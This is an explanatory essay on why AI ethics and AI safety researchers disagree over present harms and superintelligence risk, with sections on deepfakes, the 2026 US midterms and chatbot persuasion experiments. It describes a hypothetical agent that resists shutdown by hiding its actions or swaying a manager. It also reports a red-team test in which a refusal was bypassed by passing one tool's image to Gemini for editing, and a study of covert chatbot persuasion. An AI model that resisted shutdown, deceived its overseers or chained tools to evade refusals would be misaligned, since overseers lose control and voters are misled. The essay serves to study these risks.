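# Near-term AI harms and superintelligence: why researchers disagree about which to put first

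## What separates near-term from long-term AI concerns?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into near-term and long-term concerns. Near-term concerns are harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about credit or prison sentences, loss of privacy, and faked recordings of real people. Long-term concerns centre on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and on the possibility that people will lose control of it. The research communities that have grown up around these two sets of concerns, usually called AI ethics and AI safety, have argued for about a decade over whose problems should come first.

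The disagreement is partly about time, but the two communities also work from different threat models. A threat model is an account of who or what causes a harm, by what steps, and to whom.

### A faked bulletin and an agent that resists shutdown

In October 2025, two days before Ireland's presidential election, Meta removed an AI-generated video from Facebook that imitated a news bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster. In the video, a newsreader announced that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn, a fake Connolly confirmed it, and a correspondent said that there would be no vote and that her rival, Heather Humphreys, would take office. The Irish Times reported almost 30,000 views over nearly 12 hours in *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025).

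The video was a deepfake, which is an image, audio or video made or altered with AI to pass for a real recording. If whoever posted it meant viewers to believe it, it was also disinformation, which is false or misleading material spread with intent to deceive. Someone made the video with a tool that did what its user asked, and a platform carried it. The victims were Connolly and any voter who thought the bulletin was real. Connolly still won, with 63% of first-preference votes according to International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025*. The OECD nevertheless counts the episode as realised harm in *AI Deepfake Video Disrupts Irish Presidential Election* (2025), an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, on the grounds that it undermined trust in the election. Its evidence is that many people viewed and shared the video, which does not show that they believed it.

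Remedies for such fakes target people and companies. Ireland's media regulator reminded Meta of its duty to protect elections under the EU's Digital Services Act. Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission, though a Dublin lawyer told the Law Society of Ireland, in *Connolly deepfake 'highlights gap in law'* (2025), that bringing a case under current Irish law would be challenging. In the United States, four states prohibit certain deepfakes in political advertisements and 27 more require some disclosure, according to Solender (2026), in *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true*. AI ethics researchers want broader rules. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, call for regulation that ensures people can always tell when they are looking at synthetic media and makes the builders of AI systems accountable for what those systems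 produce.

The other case lies in the future. Suppose a shipping company hands its operations to an AI agent, a system that carries out long chains of actions by itself, and gives it the task of cutting costs. The agent is far more capable than the company's staff. After a month, the managers dislike its methods and decide to switch it off. An agent this capable can predict that they will do so and that costs will end up higher as a result. Plans that keep it running therefore score better on cutting costs than plans in which it stops. Unless something else in its goals counts against it, the agent picks a plan that keeps it running, perhaps by hiding what it is doing or by persuading one manager to overrule the others.

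Cutting costs is the agent's final goal, which it pursues for its own sake, while staying on is an instrumental goal, which it pursues only as a means. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals share instrumental goals such as surviving and acquiring resources. On this view, a system for playing chess or curing malaria would have the same reason to avoid shutdown as the cost-cutting agent. The mathematician Häggström (2024) makes the general argument in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent AI "will resist being turned off". Such resistance is one kind of power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to achieve one's goals, including control over resources and people.

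In this scenario, an AI system powerful enough to achieve its goals despite human opposition causes harm that nobody intended. The cause is misalignment, the failure to make a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. Because everyone could be harmed, researchers call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Their main remedy is alignment, which means making the system's goals match the intended ones. Häggström reports a growing feeling among them that alignment will not be enough, and that companies may also have to slow the development of more capable systems.

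Neither remedy does much to solve the other problem. Labeling synthetic video would not restrain the shipping agent, and the software that made the Irish video did what its user asked. This section uses "present-harms researchers", a plainer term than "AI ethics", for people who put first the harms that deployed AI systems do now, and "superintelligence-risk researchers" for people who put first the loss of human control to far more capable AI.

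### How the split came about

The fear of losing control of AI is nearly as old as the field. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to I.J. Good, who in 1965 described machines that would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. Good wrote that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. He and other early researchers expected human-level machines soon. When none appeared, the field entered a lean period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job. Many came to believe that talking about general intelligence would hurt a scientist's reputation.

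Two developments in the 2010s brought the subject back. Deep learning, a method that trains large layered networks on data, began to produce working systems for medical diagnosis and driving. Then in 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which set out the danger in a sober tone that made it harder to laugh off. In the backlash that followed, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in the *New York Times* in 2016 that worry about superintelligence was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and pointed to the sexism and racism that developers were building into systems that classify people. Crawford's article is an early statement of the distraction claim, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention, money or law away from present harms. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, objected instead that nobody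 could work productively on such a remote problem, and likened the worry to one about overpopulation on Mars.

Baum used "presentists" for people who think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists" for those who think it should go to AI that could transform the world, noting that some experts hold both views. Motives varied within each group. Crawford was a presentist out of concern about discrimination, but many presentists were computer scientists who worked on existing systems because such work was testable, and who thought the social effects were somebody else's job. Some futurists wanted to build a machine with general intelligence. Others reasoned that if all lives count equally, and most lives are still to come, then whatever could end or redirect civilisation matters most. Baum found it ironic that the same principle of equality that leads people to oppose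 racial bias also leads some futurists to pass over it. Baum proposed instead to distinguish people who want AI to benefit society from those who pursue it for its intellectual interest.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), also tried to reconcile the two sides. They described "two seemingly separate communities of researchers" and called the perceived gap between them a mistake. They argued that policies and collaborations set up now could affect how the arrival of far more capable AI turns out, so those who fear it should care about present work. Researchers working on privacy or bias could in turn use the long-term community's forecasts and contingency plans.

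Four years later the quarrel became public. In March 2023 *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Häggström. The letter covered more than its reputation suggests. Its signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether they should take over all the jobs, and whether people should risk losing control of civilisation. They wanted watermarks to distinguish real from synthetic media, outside audits, and liability for harm. The first footnote cited both Bostrom's book and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Timnit Gebru,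 Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell.

In a reply on 31 March, Gebru and the three colleagues cited with her agreed with the letter about watermarks, which they had proposed themselves, but objected to nearly everything else in it. They called its talk of powerful digital minds "fearmongering and AI hype" and blamed it on longtermism, a view in moral philosophy that gives great weight to people of the far future. They listed three harms already under way: the exploitation of workers and theft of data, the rapid spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Their deepest objection was that talking about what a digital mind might do shifts responsibility from the company to the product, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing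 their research*, that being able to ignore harms that are active now is a privilege.

In their reply, Gebru and colleagues also accused the letter's signatories of addressing none of these ongoing harms. They were right that the letter leaves out the treatment of workers and the taking of data, but the signatories did raise the problem of synthetic media and proposed a remedy that Gebru and colleagues also supported.

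On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Three of its best-known signatories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had built or were building the systems in question. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 others. Most people saw only the sentence, which did not mention propaganda or jobs. But the organisers acknowledged a "broad spectrum of important and urgent risks" in a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation among the immediate risks in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

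Looking back a year later, Häggström had expected to find the two sides accusing each other equally, but found that calls for the other side to step back came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. The closest equivalents from AI safety were an occasional snide remark and a comparison by Hinton, who ranked replacement by smarter machines as a graver threat than discrimination but added that discrimination needed urgent action. Häggström openly belongs to the AI safety side, and this is an informed impression rather than a count. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) complicates it by reporting that people in AI safety have dismissed work on bias as politically one-sided "pet issues", though the paper withholds some references to protect individuals. The two accounts may both be right, since belittling a colleague's subject is different from asking the colleague to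 stop.

### Four scales behind two words

*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) argues that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the confusion, because writers use them to mean several things at once, sometimes within one definition. For example, the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by date, as those society is grappling with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

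Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four scales: capability (how advanced an AI system the problem involves), impact (how far into the future the effects fall), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be). A problem can be low on one scale and high on another. The Irish video and the shipping agent are useful examples, as is the slow loss of trust in genuine recordings. Nate Persily of Stanford, interviewed in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026), thinks this loss of trust is the main danger of synthetic media, because once fakes are common, a politician can dismiss a real recording as another fake.

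| Example | Capability | Impact | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked withdrawal of a candidate | Existing systems | Within hours | High; it happened | Limited; one election |
| Loss of trust in genuine recordings | Existing systems | Builds up over years | Moderate | Large; whole societies |
| Agent that resists shutdown | Far beyond existing systems | Years or decades away | Low | Possibly everyone |

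Only the faked withdrawal is "near-term" in every sense. The loss of trust could result from technology no better than that used for the Irish video, but its worst effects would come later and reach much further. Prunkl and Whittlestone give similar examples, such as injustice from today's algorithms that becomes permanent inequality. They count their own research as work on such problems, and warn that when researchers have to choose between two camps, neither camp takes responsibility for them.

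The labels also lead people to misunderstand what they disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni criticized Bostrom's case using survey data suggesting that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never said it was coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom disagreed about whether work on the problem was important and feasible today, which could not be settled with the survey data.

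Certainty and extremity stand out in this scheme because they are reasons for choosing a subject. Anyone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes must accept speculation, while a researcher who insists on well-understood problems will seldom work on those outcomes. Prunkl and Whittlestone think this tension may drive the divide.

Their impact scale, however, conflates when a harm begins with how long it lasts, which they had listed separately earlier in the paper. A loss of control three years from now would begin soon and have permanent effects, so no single point on the scale describes it.

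Forecasts of superintelligence within a few years have made "long-term" a poor label. When Baum (2016) described the two groups for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, those who feared superintelligence were arguing that it deserved attention even if it was decades or centuries away. Ajeya Cotra's forecast, the most ambitious of 2020, put the median date for transformative AI three decades off. By mid-2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping "long-term" altogether. He also cautions his own side that arguments about generations thousands of years from now may have persuaded critics that the matter can wait, when the people at risk include everyone now alive. "Near-term" is a poor label too. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future, and that the word can make those who work on them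 sound short-sighted.

### People who fit neither group

Bristow and colleagues call the division into two camps a false binary. They say it leaves out regulators, security professionals, open-source developers and the "majority world" (the countries outside the rich West where most people live), among others. People can also combine views from both camps. Someone may expect AI to do most paid work soon, which sounds like AI safety, but worry mainly about who will own it, which sounds like AI ethics. Political affiliation doesn't predict a person's view either, since some people on both the left and the right take uncontrollable AI seriously and others don't.

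The largest omission is the accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster and regard regulation as the main danger. Häggström counts the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among them. Including them makes three camps, any two of which can be grouped against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström classes as an AI ethicist, argued together that existential risk from AI isn't real. The philosopher Émile Torres groups AI safety with accelerationism because both grew out of the same techno-optimistic movements. Häggström would rather see AI ethics and AI safety join forces, since both want companies to proceed with caution.

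Still, Bristow and colleagues think the disagreement is real, and they trace it to different estimates of how likely uncontrollable AI agents are. Superintelligence-risk researchers expect such agents to become possible if development continues, while present-harms researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in values. Superintelligence-risk researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while present-harms researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens. A researcher who holds both present-harms views has two separate reasons to start with the victims of today's systems, and new evidence about superintelligence could remove only the first.

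## How do deepfakes do harm, and how much has been measured?

For a deepfake to sway an election, someone has to make it, a platform or broadcaster has to carry it, some of the people who see it have to believe it, and some of those have to vote differently or stay at home. Researchers can measure the first two steps fairly well. They know much less about belief and least about votes, so the number of fakes in circulation is a poor measure of the damage.

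Deepfakes used for fraud or sexual abuse need fewer steps to do harm than those meant to change votes. A criminal who clones an executive's voice only has to fool one person with access to the company's money. A fake sexual image hurts the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake. We can therefore infer little about fraud or sexual abuse from evidence that deepfakes rarely change votes.

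### Making and spreading a fake

Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) quotes Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer who became a whistleblower, as saying that anyone can now run an information operation at very low cost and at a quality that was impossible in 2016.

AI companies could help prevent election fakes by refusing to make them. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether they do. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the results. Between February and August 2026, the center gave six chatbots false claims about elections, drawn from the social media feeds of people who deny election results. All six declined to endorse the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual errors.

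The same researchers then asked AI tools for deceptive images, video and audio, and every tool produced convincing fakes. One image showed a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box. Another was a memo on federal letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to get around. Runway, a video and image generator, drew a scene of ballot tampering but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then uploaded that picture to Google's Gemini, which changed the mail to ballots at their request.

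When they repeated the image tests in October, Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures, and Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had improved, and answered such requests with cartoons. Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* had reported that four popular image generators produced election disinformation in 41% of 160 attempts. The two groups used different prompts and tools, so their results can't show whether safeguards have improved overall, but the safeguards clearly still have gaps.

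Getting a fake in front of people is harder than making one. Haugen points out that people who post disinformation can change each copy slightly until some get past a platform's moderators. Another method is to use a real publisher's reputation. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. According to Ahmed, the operatives used ChatGPT to write the stories and create the reporters' personas. Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence operations, said that legitimate outlets were publishing the stories. Nobody has shown how many readers believed them, but readers have less reason to distrust an article in a local newspaper than an anonymous post, so this operation overcame an obstacle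 that stops many others.

Some deepfakes are used to tell people what to do. Before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, voters received automated calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and tried to discourage them from voting, PBS reported. A voter who believed the call could do what the caller wanted without changing their political opinions.

Some deepfakes do not depend on deception. In Indonesia, the party Golkar published a deepfake video of Suharto, the dictator who died in 2008, endorsing its candidates. Viewers could hardly have thought he was alive. Suharto's son-in-law, whom Golkar also supported, won the presidency soon afterwards, according to NPR (2024), but this does not show that the video helped.

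### The liar's dividend

Deepfakes can also do harm by making people doubt real recordings. In *Deep Fakes* (2019), the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for what a politician gains by dismissing a real recording as a fake. The politician doesn't need to make a deepfake to do this. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump claimed that a photograph of the crowd greeting Kamala Harris at Detroit's airport was AI-generated, although thousands of people had been there and news organisations had filmed them.

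*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, either as text or as video, and some then read a statement in which the politician called the story misinformation. The false denial raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, but not when it was shown on video. The video result is reassuring, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video was widely available, and people who have since seen hundreds of fakes may be more likely to believe a denial.

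Checking a doubtful recording is also difficult. The Brennan Center's researchers fed their fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot about a suspicious clip may therefore become more confident without being better informed.

AI's contribution to the loss of trust is hard to separate from other causes. Nate Persily told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that Americans were already losing faith in elite institutions to tell them what is true, and that AI makes this worse. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (*How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026) that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of false claims about elections, and that AI supports some of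 those claims. But Norden also blamed social media, the loss of traditional gatekeepers, and a president who repeats many of the falsehoods.

### The 2026 US midterms

The elections of 3 November 2026 were the first in the United States in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-generated advertising. By May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, had found 33 ads made or enhanced with AI, on which sponsors had spent about $20 million. The project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) lists 164 ads and just under $80 million in spending by early September. Xinhua reported that the count had reached 220 ads and more than $137 million by October, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 election cycle.

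The project's researchers found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers, and looking for signs of AI in the ads they were already monitoring. They consider their total an undercount. Michael Franz, one of the project's directors, explained in its May release, *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, that they catch obvious deepfakes but miss subtler uses of AI. But better detection can hardly explain a more than 2,700-fold rise in two years.

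The total covers any ad that the researchers knew to contain AI-made or AI-enhanced material, but only some of those ads show a real person doing or saying something that never happened. The dollar figures are estimates of what sponsors spent on each ad, so they are a better guide to how widely the ads ran than to how many people they fooled.

In the September count, Republican candidates and their allies accounted for 80% of the ads and 83% of the spending, while pro-Democratic sponsors accounted for 11% and 14%. About 69% of the ads carried no notice that they used AI. One of these showed Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, walking beside New York City's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and telling him not to say "affordable". Walker (2026) reported in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Midterm Ads* that the scene was invented and Hochul had never said this.

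James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most frequent targets. The group Citizens for Sanity posted six AI-generated ads about him over several days. PolitiFact described one in which a lifelike Talarico proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Talarico won. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, a post-election analysis for NPR, Javaid (2026) concluded that the ads had not changed the result of the midterms. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had much left to try.

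Talarico's victory is weak evidence by itself, since he might have won by more without the ads. Most of the AI advertising also supported Republicans in a year when they lost races at every level, which makes its effect hard to isolate. The results do rule out a very large effect. If AI advertising could reliably turn voters against a candidate, Republicans should have done better where they used it most, and there is no sign of that in the Texas race.

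Tech Brew's *What happened to the 'AI election'?* (2024) found little clear evidence that deepfakes had affected the 2024 presidential race, though some experts warned that the full story was not yet known. Researchers writing for Brookings noted that a few months before the vote, their database of AI-generated election content and three others like it each held fewer than 100 examples. Counts of advertisements were much better by 2026, but they still can't show how the ads affected anyone's vote.

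### Two experiments on persuasion

Experiments can answer that kind of question because researchers decide who sees what. Two large experiments from 2026 tested the related worry that AI chatbots could change political opinions by arguing with people. Neither used deepfakes, but both are relevant to disinformation because a chatbot can argue for a false claim as easily as for a true one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first released June 2026) tested whether AI could beat people who are good at persuasion. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.

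The human side included 56 elite debaters, all at least semifinalists in a major international competition and four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, 43 came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also recruited professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and ordinary people who had qualified through an online persuasion tournament.

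| Human persuaders | Opinion shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

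Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, which is the most troubling result for anyone worried about disinformation. Participants also could not tell the difference, since the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

The AI could also get people to act. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. When the researchers contacted people from the opinion experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

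The participants in those experiments had all agreed to a long conversation about politics and were paid for it. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot with web search and the other features of commercial products, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly gave some of them a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so naturally in conversation. The others kept the normal version for eight weeks, and at the end some of this second group had one conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

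Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The margin of error for the 1-point shift runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the covert argument may not have changed any votes.

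The secret instruction failed partly because the subject rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people with the altered chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, and the share rose to 60%. Still, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations. When it did, it wrote a median of 54 relevant words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up saw roughly twice as many arguments, but their opinions shifted no more than other people's.

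The need to avoid detection also limited how hard the chatbot could push. Users of the altered version were slightly more likely to say it was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed harder would probably lose more customers. Velez and colleagues think outside auditors could also detect the change by comparing a chatbot's answers to the same questions over time. But they acknowledge that a determined company could train a model to be more persuasive, which they did not attempt.

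Timing may explain part of the gap between 1 point and 21. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, but many people with the altered chatbot had last heard its arguments days or weeks before the final survey. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times as large, although this comparison was not randomised. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, only about a seventh of the AI's effect lasted for months. If the 21-point shift faded at the same rate, about 3 points would be left. This is a rough guess based on a different study, but it suggests that the lasting difference is smaller than the gap between the headline figures.

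Together, the two experiments indicate that the difficulty is getting people into the conversation. Campaigns are now trying to do that. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that some were using AI to exchange text messages with voters, and sometimes to persuade them. If many voters reply at length, results from paid experiments will become a better guide to real elections.

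### Were the fears overblown?

In October 2023, before the first big test of generative AI in elections, the social scientists Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about its effect on misinformation were overblown. They expected a larger supply of misinformation to have little effect, because there was already far more than people wanted to read. They thought more realistic fakes would add little, because people who spread falsehoods could already doctor a picture or put a false caption on a real one, and seldom needed anything more convincing. They also doubted that using AI to tailor misinformation to each reader would matter much, because there was little evidence that tailored political messages worked much better than ordinary ones.

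The argument about quantity has held up fairly well. AI advertising grew enormously between 2024 and 2026 without any visible effect on results, and even a chatbot instructed to raise a political subject seldom had a chance to do so. But demand matters less when someone pays to put a message in front of people, since viewers see a television advertisement without looking for it. The Iranian operatives likewise placed their stories where readers already went for news.

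The record on quality is mixed. Many of the 2026 ads were closer to caricature than to forgery, and their makers apparently did not think realism was essential. In conversation, however, AI has turned out to be better at arguing than the best human debaters, and its advantage comes from something people can't match by working harder. Simon and colleagues were writing about articles and images, before anyone had tested AI against those debaters.

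Their doubts about tailoring look right so far. Simon's later essay, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, cites research by the UK's AI Security Institute which found that chatbots persuade mostly by providing dense information, and that personalisation adds little. Simon still expects AI to have a limited effect on elections in the near future, because political views are hard to change and attention is scarce.

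Small effects can still matter. Velez and colleagues compare the shift from their covert chatbot with the effect of ordinary campaign advertising, and note that an effect of this size could decide a close election. Simon worries that democracy will suffer if people come to believe that elections are unfair because politicians use AI to meddle in them, even if the meddling barely happens. In a March 2026 Marist University poll, cited in FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), 85% of Americans surveyed thought that AI-generated political content would spread misinformation about the midterms. Warnings about deepfakes may therefore add to the distrust they are meant to prevent, particularly if they describe fakes as more effective than the evidence supports.

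### Fraud and sexual images

The sceptics' arguments about demand and stubborn opinions do not apply to fraud, because the target has no political loyalty to protect and one success can pay for thousands of failures. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in which the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee sent the fraudsters HK$200 million, about US$25 million.

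Totals are harder to establish than single cases. The FBI's annual report on internet crime for 2025 recorded more than 22,000 complaints that involved AI, with losses of about $890 million, or about 4% of the nearly $21 billion lost to internet crime of every kind. The AI total includes scams in which AI only wrote the messages, so it overstates deepfakes' share. But many victims never report a fraud, and others never learn that the voice on the phone was synthetic.

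People discussing deepfakes often cite a much larger figure, a 2024 forecast by the consultancy Deloitte that generative AI could push US fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027. The starting figure is close to the total that Americans reported losing to internet crime in 2023, and most of that crime needed no AI. The $40 billion is therefore a forecast for fraud in general, not a measurement of losses from deepfakes.

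Sexual images made without consent are the oldest widespread use of the technology. *The State of Deepfakes* (2019), a report by the security company Deeptrace, counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, 96% of which were pornography made without the consent of the people in it. Making such a video took some skill at the time, but by the end of 2025 a one-sentence request was enough to produce a sexualized image. Users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs with requests that Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, show the women in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly.

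The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that the chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images on X in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate does not separate images made with consent from those made without it, so the number of victims is unknown. But a count of images comes much closer to measuring harm for sexual deepfakes than for political ones, because the harm begins when someone makes and shares the picture, whether or not viewers believe it is real.

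Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January 2026, and Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into X. The company first restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

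## Why do some researchers put present harms first?

Many of the best-known cases that present-harms researchers study involve software that makes decisions about people. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases of unemployment fraud. Brian Russell, one of the accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also describes Davone Jackson, who lost low-income housing because a tenant-screening tool gave him a false arrest record. He then spent nearly a year in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Police arrested Robert Williams because of a false facial-recognition match. Other harms come from surveillance. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, lists facial recognition that identifies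 protesters, border agencies that judge asylum seekers' honesty from their voices and expressions, and handheld devices that direct Amazon's warehouse workers and monitor their bathroom breaks. The article also mentions automated weapons that target Palestinians' neighbourhoods, but gives no details of the weapons or the strikes.

People who put present harms first argue that these harms are documented while superintelligence is conjecture, that they fall on identifiable people who often have little power, and that known remedies exist. They also argue that talk of rogue machines obscures the responsibility of companies and states, and that warnings of doom benefit the firms that issue them. These arguments don't depend on one another, and few authors make all five.

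### Documented harms and conjectured ones

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made the argument from evidence in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), a reply to the extinction statement of May 2023. They wrote that biased decisions, loss of privacy and AI's effects on workers were existing, well-documented risks, while extinction was hypothetical and very unlikely. They pointed out that AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. An AI could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and building such an automated economy would take a long time and give people many chances to step in.

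Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguished documented risks from conjectured ones more carefully in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations need that long to restructure around a new tool, and they expect people to stay in control throughout.

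Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if its true probability may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then showed whether it was on course. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no observation made today will show whether one will start. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid and call it by far the most speculative risk they discuss.

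Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason is that organisations see how a technology performs in minor roles before they trust it with important ones. Suppose a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before anyone gave a similar system control of something important. A system might still behave well in tests and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models had already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internals, using other AI systems to detect deception, and relying on further safeguards outside the model.

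The asteroid comparison supports research on misalignment more strongly than the word "speculative" suggests. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 until they knew whether it would hit Earth, even though the risk might be zero. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the need for such research and make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. They object to drastic restrictions that governments might adopt before the results are in.

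In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (30 November 2025), El Louadi states that nobody has observed any of the things an AI catastrophe would require: AI that keeps improving itself, AI with strategic awareness of its own, or lethal misalignment that resists correction. El Louadi infers that near-term catastrophe is improbable and that governments should deal with job losses, bias and concentrated power instead.

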